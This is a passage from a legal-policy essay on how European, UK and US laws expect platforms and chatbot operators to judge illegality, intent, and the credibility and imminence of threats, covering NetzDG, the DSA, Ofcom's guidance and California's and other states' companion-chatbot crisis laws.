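The German ministry's draft would also have required networks to remove every copy of an unlawful post, but the Bundestag left that duty out. Two years later, in a defamation case, the EU's highest court allowed national courts to impose a similar duty.

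A Facebook user had shared an article about the Austrian Green politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, with a comment that called her, among other things, a "corrupt oaf". Austrian courts found the comment defamatory. She wanted Facebook to remove it along with identical and equivalent statements, and the question was whether such an order broke the EU's ban on making hosts monitor content generally. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), a court may order a host to remove identical content, whoever posts it. It may order the removal of equivalent content on three conditions:

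1. The message remains essentially unchanged.
2. The content contains the elements specified in the court's order, such as the name of the person defamed.
3. Differences in wording do not require the host "to carry out an independent assessment".

The host can then use automated search tools. This resembles hash matching.

A classifier can easily match the misspelling "corupt oaf" to the original insult, "corrupt oaf". "Glawischnig is a bungling crook" may carry the same message in new words, and people can disagree about whether deciding that requires an independent assessment. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the EU Court of Justice located the illegality in "the message conveyed" and not in particular words. Critics replied that only people can interpret a message (Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019)). Even an order limited to identical content would, on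 its face, cover a newspaper report on the case that quotes the insult.

Stanford CIS (2019), a research centre on internet law, pointed out that if a monitoring order is lawful only when the host need not assess anything, a court seemingly cannot order the host to have employees check the filter's results. This condition keeps companies from having to act as judges, but it also removes the people who might notice the newspaper. The Court later used a similar limit in its ruling on copyright filters.

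### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act replaced national schemes of this kind. It has applied to all platforms since February 2024, and Germany repealed most of NetzDG that May. Platforms must now decide on reports "in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" rather than within 24 hours or seven days. The Act leaves open exactly what this involves. For example, *How to Apply the Notice and Action Requirements under Art. 16(6)*, a legal article on the provision, raises the question of whether a diligent platform has to enforce its own community standards.

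Article 16(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) keeps the evident illegality test. A host is not liable for illegal content that it doesn't know about. A user's notice gives it that knowledge only if a diligent provider could identify the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Otherwise, the notice does not remove the host's protection from liability if it leaves the post up.

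This is a lower bar than "manifestly illegal", a term the Act reserves for other purposes, such as suspending users who repeatedly post illegal content. Under its recitals, content is manifestly illegal when this is evident to a layperson without any substantive analysis. A diligent provider, by contrast, presumably has some legal staff and can examine a post more closely.

The notice also supplies evidence. Suppose a user writes that a named shopkeeper was convicted of selling stolen goods. Neither a person nor a classifier could determine from the post alone whether it is defamatory, but most people could if the shopkeeper's notice included the acquittal. Under NetzDG, the post would have fallen into the slower category because its legality depended on a fact.

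### Whether a better model changes the argument

The case for these laws comes down to a short argument:

1. The law may make a company remove only content that it can recognise as illegal without legal assessment.
2. Automated tools can recognise that content.
3. The duty is therefore proportionate, because it neither makes the company a judge nor obliges it to examine everything by hand.

The second premise was always doubtful for hate speech, because what is evident to a person may not be evident to software. Most readers can tell when a comedian is impersonating a racist, but a filter that matches words cannot. The premise holds reasonably well for orders like the one in Glawischnig-Piesczek, where a judge has already decided and the software only looks for repetitions. It never held for new posts reported by users, and NetzDG's staff requirements suggest that the ministry expected people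 to assess those.

Contextual models fix the problem with the second premise, but they also give reason to doubt the first. If a model can read the post, the thread and the text of section 130 and give a reasoned legal opinion in a few seconds, it is no longer clear why the duty should cover only evident cases. Researchers have begun to test models on these offences, and the argument here depends on the models doing well.

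One answer is that the limit should then be dropped, because its only purpose was to reduce the work of assessment. The official reasoning gives this some support. The German ministry justified the 24 hours on the ground that no laborious examination was needed, and the EU Court was concerned not to place an excessive burden on the host. The French Council relied partly on how hard it is to assess so many reports in a day. These reasons weaken when assessment takes little effort. The victim of subtle incitement is also no better off than the victim of crude incitement, so it is hard to defend leaving unlawful posts up merely because a human reviewer would once have needed a week to assess them.

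The other answer is that the limit concerns who decides. The French Council's first objection was that no judge was involved, and a better classifier doesn't change that. The person who posted still gets no hearing before removal. A model that works through the elements of section 130, weighs two readings and concludes that the post is probably criminal has carried out a detailed legal examination, even if it did so quickly. If two competent lawyers would disagree about a post, its illegality isn't evident, however confident the model's answer is. A single model also repeats its mistakes across every similar post, whereas courts can correct one another.

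The second answer seems to me stronger on removal, mainly because difficult cases are often hard for lack of facts, not reasoning power. Legal skill can't reveal whether the shopkeeper was convicted, for example. The first answer is more convincing on deadlines. Seven days to assess a post is generous if a model can prepare the analysis in seconds. A model could also do the sorting that hurried reviewers did under NetzDG, separating the mosque threat from the merely hostile remark. Operators would have to accept "not evident" as a result and leave those posts up or send them to a person.

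The EU Court has imposed one duty that applies even without a notice. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, an anonymous user of a Romanian online marketplace posted a false advertisement offering sexual services in a woman's name, with her photographs. The site removed it promptly after she complained. According to EMR's *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Media Services* (2026), the judgment makes the marketplace responsible under data protection law for personal data in the advertisements it publishes. Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, beliefs or sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data describes. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that person's explicit consent or another legal exception.

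Nothing in such an advertisement makes it evidently illegal, because a genuine one could be identical. Under the Court's solution, software has to judge what the text is about, a semantic but fairly easy question, and an identity check settles most of the rest. Hate speech law has no equivalent of the identity check, since the author's identity rarely decides whether a post incites hatred.

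## Intent: inferring a state of mind from text

Most criminal offences depend on what a person had in mind when they acted. No document records this for someone posting a message, whereas an identity check can establish who placed an advertisement. Inferring intent is difficult partly because the word has three meanings, which laws and company policies often don't distinguish.

A speaker's meaning is what they want the reader to understand. A speaker's plan is what they are going to do, whether or not they mention it. The mental element is the state of mind that an offence requires, such as a wish to frighten or, for recklessness, carrying on despite a known risk. The four test messages show how far these can differ:

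| Message | Speaker's meaning | Speaker's plan | Mental element of a threat or abuse offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftovers | Annoyance | None | Absent, unless the speaker wants to scare the brother |
| Novelist's draft | Menace, from an invented character | To write a scene | Absent, unless somebody sends the speech to a real person |
| Rifle | A visit to Ellis, with a rifle | An errand or an attack | Probably absent either way, since Ellis is not the audience |
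| Quoted slur | That a colleague used the word | To complain | Absent |

A person can have the mental element of a threat offence without planning to carry out the threat. If a man sends the villain's speech to his former wife to frighten her, that intent can be enough, even if he does not plan to go near her house. The sender of the rifle message, by contrast, may be planning a murder without having threatened anybody.

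AB 1988 concerns plans and desires, whereas the UK's Online Safety Act concerns the mental element. A classifier trained to detect "intent" under one law will therefore make systematic mistakes under the other.

### Section 192 of the Online Safety Act

Section 192, headed *Providers' judgements about the status of content*, sets out how companies must decide whether content is illegal. Under subsection 1, it applies whenever a company's systems, processes or risk assessments involve judging what kind of content something is, so it covers software as well as moderators.

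Under subsection 2, the company must use all relevant information that is reasonably available to it. Under subsection 3, what counts as available depends on the company's size and capacity, and on whether people, automated systems or both make the judgment. The subsection does not specify whether automation increases or reduces the information that counts as available. Software may have less information than a moderator because it cannot call anyone to ask what a message meant. It may also have more, because a language model can read three months of conversation, which a moderator with thirty seconds cannot do.

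Ofcom has so far avoided the question. It takes a "technology-agnostic" approach and assumes that any relevant information available to a large company is available to the smallest. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), the statement that accompanied the first version of its guidance, explains that the main automated tools Ofcom was then recommending only matched content against known items, and that Ofcom expected the more complex judgments to arise mostly from complaints.

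That reasoning is getting weaker. In November 2026 the online safety minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that Ofcom was recommending technology to detect previously unidentified CSAM images (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). Parliament has 40 days to object. Ofcom also plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending such technology to a wider range of harms. If it recommends classifiers for threats or hate speech, it will have to decide how much context to give them.

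Subsection 4 limits the rest of the test to illegal content and fraudulent advertisements. Subsection 5 sets the standard, which requires a company to treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that it is. What probability "reasonable grounds" implies is a separate problem.

Under subsection 6, the company must have reasonable grounds to infer "all elements necessary for the commission of the offence, including mental elements", and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed. Read literally, this treats mixed evidence about the mental element differently from mixed evidence about a defence. If there are reasonable grounds to infer that a poster meant to cause alarm, the mental element is satisfied and the post must be removed, even if there are also grounds to infer that he was joking. But the post can stay up if there are reasonable grounds to infer a defence,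 even when there are also grounds to doubt it. The outcome can therefore depend on whether the law treats an excuse as a defence or as a reason why the mental element was missing.

Ofcom softens this by telling companies to draw one reasonable inference from all the circumstances, including signs of humour. The test is still very different from the German constitutional rule, which requires a court to rule out the lawful readings before it can convict.

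Subsection 8 lets Ofcom consider whether a company's judgments, including automated ones, follow this approach. Ofcom does not rule on individual posts.

### Content posted by a bot

Subsection 7 covers bots and other automated tools. Ofcom notes that bots "are not alive, so cannot commit offences." The company instead has to consider the state of mind of the person it may assume controls the bot, or of the actual controller if it knows who that is.

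This works for the bots that Ofcom describes, which carry out tasks that somebody programmed, such as posting weather forecasts or sending phishing messages. Whoever set up a phishing bot presumably wanted to defraud people, and the company can infer that without knowing who they are. The same applies when a hacker takes over somebody's account, because the hacker's state of mind is then the one that counts.

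The rule works much less well for a language model that composes its own replies. Suppose a chatbot account on a social network urges a distressed user to hurt themselves. The person running the account may not have wanted this, or even know about it. On a literal reading there is then no intent and no offence, although the same words from a human user would probably be illegal. A company could avoid this result by assuming that whoever controls the account meant harm, but that assumption would usually be false.

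In *Illegal Harms updates* (2026), Ofcom confirmed that its codes apply to AI-generated content that users share and to AI services that fall within the Act. It declined for now to add generative AI to its risk profiles, the lists of risk factors that companies must take into account, because that would require a wider review of all the offences. It did not discuss whose intent to attribute to a chatbot.

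### How Ofcom makes a state of mind observable

Ofcom cannot waive the mental element, which is part of the criminal law. It can only tell companies what evidence supports an inference, and the evidence varies greatly between offences:

| Basis for the inference | Offence | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| The act of posting | "Making" CSAM; possessing extreme pornography | Under Ofcom's 2023 proposal, posting the material is enough |
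| A default, with exceptions | Resharing an intimate image without the subject's consent | The company infers that the user had no reasonable belief in consent, unless there is evidence that they took steps to check |
| Likely effect | Threats likely to cause fear or alarm | If a reasonable person would probably be afraid, the company infers the required state of mind |
| Audience | Threats likely to cause harassment or distress | The company infers awareness if the threat is obvious and has a wide reach, but less readily if only like-minded users will come across it |
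| An accumulation of signs | Sexual exploitation of adults | Enough risk factors together make a post illegal, absent evidence to the contrary |
| An outside expert | Certain financial offences | The company adopts the opinion of the Financial Conduct Authority |

The methods at the top of the table are close to rules in Kaplow's sense. Once a company knows that a user has reshared an intimate image without the subject's consent, it has very little left to judge. Lists of signs are less stable. For fraud, Ofcom first proposed specific combinations of indicators that would justify an inference, then made the list illustrative because criminals would soon make it outdated.

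Ofcom also lets companies apply the offence with the simplest criteria. A post that amounts to harassment is illegal content, so the company does not have to decide whether it is also stalking. For threats, Ofcom starts with section 38 of the Criminal Justice and Licensing (Scotland) Act 2010, because it is the broadest offence. The Online Safety Act applies this Scottish offence even when the poster, the reader and the company are all in England.

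This choice has a large effect on intent. English offences that can be committed recklessly usually require that the defendant actually recognised the risk, while the Scottish test is usually what a reasonable person would have realised. A company applying the Scottish offence can therefore infer the sender's state of mind largely from the likely effect of the message. This makes a classifier easier to build, because a model can estimate how an ordinary reader would react without knowing anything about the author.

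Companies also have to keep up with changes to the guidance, which Ofcom has replaced three times since December 2024, most recently on 16 November 2026, according to its *Online safety regulatory documents*. One revision corrected an annex on terrorism that had misrepresented a piece of case law by omitting the word "not", as Ofcom's *Updated illegal content judgements guidance* explains. The main text had stated the law correctly. A lawyer might have noticed the contradiction, but a language model given only the annex as its policy could have applied the case backwards.

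### One offence, from statute to classifier

The test for encouraging or assisting suicide is harder to meet than the test for threats, because recklessness is not enough. In England and Wales, a poster commits the offence under section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961 if they do something that could encourage or help another person to end their life, or to try to, and if they intend to encourage or help. The post need not address a particular person. Neither attempting suicide nor expressing suicidal thoughts is a crime, so a classifier that only detects the topic will flag many lawful posts.

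Ofcom breaks the offence down into indicators, which correspond roughly to what a contextual model would have to receive:

| Question | Points towards the offence | Points away from it | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the post encourage suicide? | Pressure, blackmail, friendly persuasion, praise for a stated intention | Glorification with nothing more | The post and the one it answers |
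| Could it assist suicide? | Specific, practical instructions | General discussion | The post and any page it links to |
| Did the poster intend that? | Urging on someone who seems about to act; targeted and persistent messages | A flippant remark in an argument; a joke in poor taste; an account of the poster's own experience; philosophical discussion or news | The thread, and earlier messages from the same account |

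Ofcom's own examples show why a word list fails to identify intent. "You should kill yourself" is explicit, but in a heated argument it is unlikely to justify an inference of intent. "You should do it" contains no alarming word, but it does justify that inference as a reply to somebody who has written that they are thinking of ending their life. Under a post about leaving a job, the same reply is ordinary encouragement. A contextual model could distinguish the last two cases if it were also given the post being replied to.

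In other cases, the text is not enough to establish intent. Suppose the person who replied "you should do it" thought the original post was a joke and was playing along. They had no intent, but the thread looks the same as it would if they had been serious. The guidance leads the company to remove the reply, which is probably the right decision for the reader's safety, even though it wrongly attributes intent to the person who wrote it.

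Fiction is difficult for the same reason as the novelist's draft. Ofcom considers fictional descriptions unlikely to involve intent, unless they serve as a reference for instructions or the fictional setting seems to hide the real meaning. A classifier can detect that a story contains far more practical detail than the plot needs, but this does not by itself establish intent, because many novelists include more research than their stories need.

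Removing lawful posts also does harm. Many people who post about suicide are in distress and looking for others who have felt the same way, and Ofcom warns that removal can worsen their isolation and add to the stigma around the subject. A company that lowers its threshold for removal to be safe therefore puts some of the people it wants to protect at risk.

The indicators also do not match the information that Ofcom lists as reasonably available for this offence. The list covers the post, enough of the immediately preceding messages to show the nature of the thread, and whatever a complainant supplies. Persistence is one of the best signs of intent, but if the earlier messages are in other threads, a company that keeps to the list will not find them. Companies should use further information if they hold it and can lawfully process it, but they do not have to search for it.

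### The 2026 update

In December 2025 the government added two offences to the Act's priority list: encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, and cyberflashing, which means sending someone a picture of genitals without their agreement. Ofcom consulted on changes to its guidance from 24 March to 24 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened consultation on Draft Update Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*. Ofcom received 16 responses and published its decisions on 25 June.

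Much of the update was reorganisation. Ofcom put self-harm and suicide in one chapter but kept separate definitions, because they remain separate offences. Several charities had warned that the two differ in intent and context. The Online Safety Act Network, a civil society group that follows the Act, objected that the self-harm offence covers successive acts that become serious only in combination, which makes it hard to identify any one post as illegal. Ofcom kept the definition because it comes from the law. It also declined to list examples of serious self-harm, partly because a list could draw attention to extremely harmful acts.

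Ofcom also deleted its examples of coded language because vulnerable readers could have searched for them. The National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health replied that services could build better safeguards if they had safe access to known dangerous search terms. Ofcom accepted that sharing the terms safely could help, but not in a public document. The guidance therefore describes evasion tactics without listing the vocabulary, which anyone writing a policy for a language model must collect elsewhere.

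The sharpest disagreement was about intent in cyberflashing. To commit the offence, the sender must either intend to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or be seeking sexual gratification and be reckless about causing them. In 2023 Ofcom proposed that in most cases companies could not infer an intention to cause distress, but in December 2024 it decided that they usually could. The 2026 draft kept the later position, except where there is evidence that the recipient consented or where people commonly exchange intimate images on the service without prior agreement.

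Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, argued that exchanging images is routine among its users, so an unsolicited picture there is not evidence of ill will. It feared that the rules would disproportionately affect LGBT people. The Online Safety Act Network and the End Violence Against Women Coalition objected that Ofcom had created an "exemption" contrary to the law. Ofcom denied this and confirmed its proposal, saying that the offence is the same everywhere but the mental element may be missing where recipients generally welcome such pictures. Companies still have to assess suspected cases on those services using the information they have.

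Ofcom has the stronger legal argument, because the offence requires intent or recklessness and an explicit picture alone proves neither. But its default depends on how senders on a service usually behave, and an individual sender may not fit that pattern. The default favours a man who sends pictures on Grindr to humiliate somebody, because other users there usually send them for other reasons. On an ordinary messaging app, a man who misread a flirtation is treated as at least reckless unless the conversation shows consent. A classifier can apply the default if it recognises the image and the service, but it needs the surrounding messages to identify the exceptions.

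### Single posts and whole systems

The Online Safety Act Network had criticised the first draft more broadly in 2023, arguing that the Act regulates the design of services, whereas the guidance concentrated on whether to take down individual items. It wanted Ofcom to consider how a system could supply evidence of the mental element, such as patterns of posting in harassment cases and networks between users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and the domestic abuse charity Refuge made similar points.

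Ofcom replied in its December 2024 statement. It expanded the parts of the guidance that deal with risk assessment, but for the most part it refused to treat patterns and networks as evidence of illegality, for these reasons:

- It had no evidence of how the behaviour of harassers differs from that of political activists, sellers or people looking for a date.
- Inferring illegality from a user's connections would interfere with privacy and freedom of association, for other users as well as the suspect.
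- It could not call information reasonably available without being able to assess the accuracy, bias and effect on rights of the technology needed to obtain it.
- Steps that companies should take to make their services safer belong in the codes of practice. Guidance that went further would be unenforceable.

The last reason is persuasive, since section 192 concerns judgments about content and the Act has other provisions about design. For example, companies must reduce the risk that people use their services to facilitate priority offences. An adult chatting to a child may be preparing an offence without having posted anything illegal. The company can restrict contact between strangers and children without deciding what that adult wants. Risk assessments also let companies reason about probabilities across a whole service without inferring a particular user's intent.

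The first reason is weaker. A harasser often differs from a canvasser by carrying on after the recipient has objected or blocked the account, and a platform normally has a record of both. Ofcom recognises repeated unwanted contact as a form of harassment, but it relies on complaints to identify it.

Privacy is the more serious obstacle. The British and Irish Law, Education and Technology Association predicted that companies would monitor users' behaviour to comply with the guidance, whether or not Ofcom asked them to. Ofcom answered that it could not control how companies chose to comply.

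By June 2026 Ofcom's position had moved slightly. When a respondent, Iris Anticipa, proposed adding repeated engagement to the guidance, Ofcom again refused, but said that companies that already have relevant evidence of patterns should use it in their judgments. A company that never links a user's messages together has no such evidence, so this gives cautious companies little reason to start linking them.

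*Ofcom's illegal content judgements guidance*, another critique of the draft, objects that Ofcom looks for criminal conduct rather than for content associated with an offence. Under the second approach, a company could remove a post because it is the kind offenders produce, without judging its author's state of mind. Subsection 6 seems to rule this out, because it expressly mentions mental elements.

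### Whether inferred intent is only typical wording

Critics can also object that a company inferring intent from text alone learns only what people who write that way usually intend, not what the particular author intended. On this view, "intent" becomes another name for typical wording. This is almost literally true of a trained classifier, which learns which phrases occur in messages that people have labelled as intentional.

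Such a system would misjudge two groups most. People who write in unusual ways, because of a second language, a subculture or a dark sense of humour, would look guilty more often than they are. People who plan harm but write calmly, like the possible attacker in the rifle message, would look innocent. Ofcom's advice that moderators should be culturally aware and check for dark comedy helps the first group but does little about the second.

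One argument for letting classifiers judge intent is that courts cannot observe it either. A jury infers it from what the defendant did and the surrounding circumstances, such as what he bought, what he had said before and how he behaved afterwards. If such an inference is enough for a criminal conviction, it should be enough for removing a post.

This answers the claim that inferred intent is not real intent, but it doesn't justify inferring intent from text alone. A court can learn whether Ellis lent somebody a rifle and hear the defendant's explanation before deciding. A platform usually receives the explanation only on appeal, after it has removed the post. A contextual model that has the earlier messages comes closer to having the evidence a court would have, because those messages are evidence of conduct and circumstances.

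Under section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, a court in England does not have to infer that somebody intended a result merely because it was the natural and probable consequence of what they did. It must consider all the evidence. Ofcom's method for threats uses the likely effect of a message to determine the sender's state of mind, which comes close to the automatic inference that section 8 rejects. That is defensible for the Scottish offence, because recklessness there usually depends on what a reasonable person would have realised. A company that reused the classifier to detect encouragement of suicide, where the law requires actual intent, would be applying the wrong test.

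## Credibility and imminence in chatbot conversations

Even a correct inference about what somebody intends leaves open whether they are likely to act, and how soon. Laws and company policies on chatbots often pack both questions into the phrase "credible and imminent". Credibility has four parts:

- Sincerity: the person means what the words say.
- Specificity: the message identifies a target, place, time or method.
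- Capability: the person has the means, such as a weapon.
- Plan: the person has decided on steps, or begun to take them.

Imminence is how soon the act would happen, which is separate from credibility. A student who buys ammunition in September for an attack on next June's graduation poses a credible threat but not an imminent one. A drunk man who types that he will kill his boss tonight describes an imminent act but probably won't carry it out.

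Professionals who assess threats use similar distinctions. *The School Shooter* (2000), an FBI report by Mary Ellen O'Toole, grades threats from low to high by how direct, detailed and plausible they are, and puts those that suggest concrete preparation, such as practising with a weapon, at the top. For suicide, the Columbia scale, a standard clinical questionnaire, has five levels, from a wish to be dead to active thoughts with a specific plan and some intent to carry it out. A clinician places a patient on this scale by asking questions, but a classifier has only what the user wrote.

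Three of the test messages show how the parts come apart. The quoted slur contains no threat.

| Message | Sincerity | Specificity | Capability | Plan | Imminence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftovers | Almost certainly absent | A target | Unknown | None | None |
| Novelist's draft | Absent, if there is a novel | A deadline but no name | Unknown | None outside the story | Friday, in the story |
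| Rifle | Unclear, because no harm is stated | A person, a date and a weapon | Apparently present | At least a visit | Depends on today's date |

A threat is not credible unless it is sincere, so even a detailed threat in a novelist's draft does not qualify. A single score does not show which element of credibility is missing, and moderators need to know because a missing weapon and a missing motive require different inquiries.

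Requiring both credibility and imminence narrows the test considerably. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a user is planning a murder, and a 20% chance that a real plan would be carried out within days. The probability that the threat is both credible and imminent is 10%. A company that acts only when this probability exceeds 50% would therefore do nothing, despite the 50% chance that the user is planning a murder.

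### What true-threat law leaves out

The First Amendment doesn't protect "true threats", so the American case law on them seems an obvious source for a definition. *Watts v. United States* (1969) concerned a young man who said at a political rally that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Supreme Court considered the conditional wording and the crowd's laughter, and held that the remark was political hyperbole. The same words would have been much more worrying in a private letter.

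The later cases concern the speaker's state of mind. Anthony Elonis posted violent lyrics on Facebook about his estranged wife and others, and said that writing them was therapeutic. The trial judge had let the jury convict if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts as threats. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the federal statute requires more than negligence. The Court did not decide whether recklessness was enough.

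In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment requires the state to prove at least recklessness when it prosecutes someone for threats, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would regard his messages as threatening violence. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer who didn't know him, opening a new account whenever she blocked him. Some of the messages were hostile, but many were ordinary remarks. A classifier that judged each message alone would have let most of them through, since much of what frightened her was that they kept coming.

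This case law is a poor specification for a chatbot's classifier, because it concerns when the state may punish speech. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Court explained that a speaker can make a true threat without intending to carry it out. A chatbot operator, however, mainly has to find users who might carry out an attack, like the user in the rifle message.

### Three Californian triggers

California legislators have worded the trigger for an operator's duty differently in three bills since 2025. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) is in force. AB 1988, the bill on credible crisis expressions, never became law. SB 1119, or Adam's Law (CalMatters, 2026), takes effect in July 2027.

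| | SB 243 | AB 1988 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users covered | All | All | Under 18 |
| Danger | Suicide or self-harm | Harm to the user or to others | Suicide or self-harm |
| Trigger | The user "expresses" it | A statement "reasonably indicates" intent or desire, in context | "The operator determines" that there is a threat |
| Credibility | Not required | Required by name, but defined only through the trigger | Required |
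| Imminence | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Response | Referral to a crisis service | A warning, then a pause until a person has reviewed the messages | Notice to a linked parent, or a direct route to a helpline |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by injured users, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The same | Penalties of up to $5,000 per child for negligence and $15,000 for intentional violations; lawsuits for actual damages |

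"Expresses" is the easiest standard to meet. A student who writes that an exam makes her want to die has, in the literal sense, expressed suicidal ideation. The low standard is reasonable because the response it triggers is also the mildest, and an unnecessary hotline number does the student little harm. But it makes the official statistics hard to interpret. From July 2027 operators must report each year how many referrals they issued, and a company that displays the hotline at any mention of death will report more referrals than a careful competitor, even if its users are no more at risk.

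Under the February 2026 version of AB 1988, the chatbot itself would have detected a crisis expression, offered support and, if the user repeated or escalated it, paused the conversation for 20 minutes. No person had to be involved. The April amendments moved detection to a monitoring system run by the operator and extended the pause until a human moderator had decided what to do.

The bill's findings help to explain the change. One, in the text on GovBuddy, is that companion chatbots "are not suitable to perform diagnosis, crisis counseling, or risk assessment". Deciding whether an expression is credible is a risk assessment, so the February version gave software a task that the bill's own findings ruled out. In the April version, the machine's decision was more like a provisional alarm, although the first warning to the user would still have gone out without human review.

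According to another finding, moments of suicidal or violent intent often consist of acute distress rather than fixed intent, which is a good argument for a short interruption. The amended bill's drawback was that it set no deadline for the review, so someone who wrote to a chatbot at three in the morning could have had the conversation replaced by a hotline number until an employee reviewed the case.

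AB 1988's author, Assembly Member Gail Pellerin, had three Senate committee hearings cancelled in June 2026, the last on 26 June. The bill lapsed at the end of the two-year session.

### How many users are involved

The best-known estimates of how often suicidal thoughts appear in chatbot conversations come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025. About 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to roughly 1.2 million people a week.

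These are estimates from OpenAI's own detection tools, and the company warned that small differences in measurement have a large effect on the results for something so rare. The estimates also don't measure credibility or imminence. "Potential planning" presumably covers people at immediate risk, people with a long history of such thoughts, and some who were writing about a character.

The figures still give an idea of the work AB 1988 would have created. At the same rate, a companion service with a million weekly users would have 1,500 in this category each week. If a third of those users set off a second detection within 72 hours, moderators would have to review 500 paused conversations a week.

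OpenAI also reported that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether the model's responses in these conversations were desirable. If half the responses were desirable, two raters who guessed would agree half the time, so the experts' agreement beyond chance would be only 42% to 54% of the maximum possible. These ratings are only indirect evidence about credibility because the experts judged the chatbot's answers, not the user's danger. If clinicians agree no better about which users are in danger, a classifier as good as a clinician would still appear to be wrong about a quarter of the time when tested against another clinician's labels.

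### Adam's Law and the operator that does not look

In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on chatbots and children, but promised to develop another, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. He signed Adam's Law in September 2026 as part of a package described in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). Most of the law concerns matters other than crises, including audits and limits on flattery. Its crisis clause applies if the operator "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. The operator must then do at least one of two things: notify the parent, if the accounts are linked and notice would not put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis helpline.

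On a literal reading, an operator that never makes this determination never acquires the duty. It also isn't clear who or what "determines". If a classifier score above a threshold counts as a determination, the operator can limit its duties by setting the threshold high. If only a human decision counts, the operator can avoid them by never having a person review flagged conversations.

Other provisions also tempt operators to avoid making a determination. Once an operator has notified a parent under this clause, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and may not delete the account in that time. A family's lawyer would want those records. An operator that offers only the helpline seems to escape the preservation duty unless it learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. Families can sue over harm that results from a violation, but an operator that made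 no determination has not violated this clause.

However, the operator can't ignore its users altogether. Adam's Law keeps the referral duty of SB 243, so software still has to notice when somebody expresses suicidal thoughts. The Act also requires a documented crisis protocol, a risk assessment, and measures that reasonably mitigate the risks found, and it leaves duties under other laws intact. The wording therefore gives an operator little incentive to miss a crisis expression, but it does create an incentive to display the hotline number without finding out how serious the danger is.

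California already has a model for closing this gap. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim when the therapist determines, "or pursuant to the standards of his profession should determine," that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Adam's Law has an equivalent of the actual determination but not of the "should determine" standard.

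There are reasonable arguments for leaving out the second half. Suppose a service has 100,000 child users, of whom 10 are in credible and imminent danger, and its classifier catches 9 of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would also flag about 100 children who are in no such danger, so roughly eleven of every twelve notices to parents would be mistaken. (These numbers are invented, but the real share of children in such danger is unlikely to be higher.) An operator facing a penalty for every threat it should have recognised would have good reason to send all of these notices. Some children would then learn not to tell the chatbot anything, and for others the notice would go to the parent who is causing their distress.

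Unlike chatbot operators so far, therapists also have professional standards for interpreting a legal "should." Even for therapists, the effects of a duty to warn are disputed. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) that state laws imposing a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients became less candid or therapists avoided dangerous ones. This is a single statistical study of therapists, not chatbots, but it makes it harder to assume that a stricter duty saves lives.

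Privacy is another argument for the wording. ACLU of Rhode Island's *AI Companions* (2026) supported the state's chatbot bill but urged caution about any protocol that would require operators to keep monitoring conversations or retain logs. A law that punished every failure to identify a threat would push operators to do both.

These arguments are good reasons not to penalise an honest mistake about credibility, but much weaker reasons to let an operator decline to form a view about a child whose message its own software has flagged. The legislature could have required operators to assess each flagged expression and left the conclusion to them. Operators would have had to review somewhat more conversations, but only those in which the child had already said something alarming.

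### New York and the other states

New York's companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025, addresses the problem more directly by making detection a duty. An operator may not provide an AI companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, so an operator that doesn't look for them is breaking the law. When the system detects such an expression, it must refer the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

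New York's protocol has no test of credibility or imminence and no step beyond the referral. The law also does not cover threats to others. In October 2026 the state added broader restrictions on chatbots' behaviour with children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

Twelve states now have companion chatbot laws, all of which require protocols for detecting suicidal ideation or self-harm and referring the user to help (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation when the signs are repeated or severe. In Oregon, operators must use clinical expertise to decide what further help the chatbot gives someone who continues after receiving the crisis resources.

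Only a few states include danger to other people. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) names Connecticut and Rhode Island, whose thresholds are nearly opposite. Connecticut's bill covers expressions "clearly showing a risk of suicide, self-harm, or imminent physical violence", as quoted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). The Rhode Island Legislature's *S 2195 Substitute A* (2026), which legislators later amended, covers "possible physical harm to others expressed by a user". The leftovers message arguably expresses possible harm to a brother, but it doesn't clearly show a risk. Rhode Island's wording would probably cover the rifle message too, but Connecticut's probably wouldn't unless earlier messages made the danger plain.

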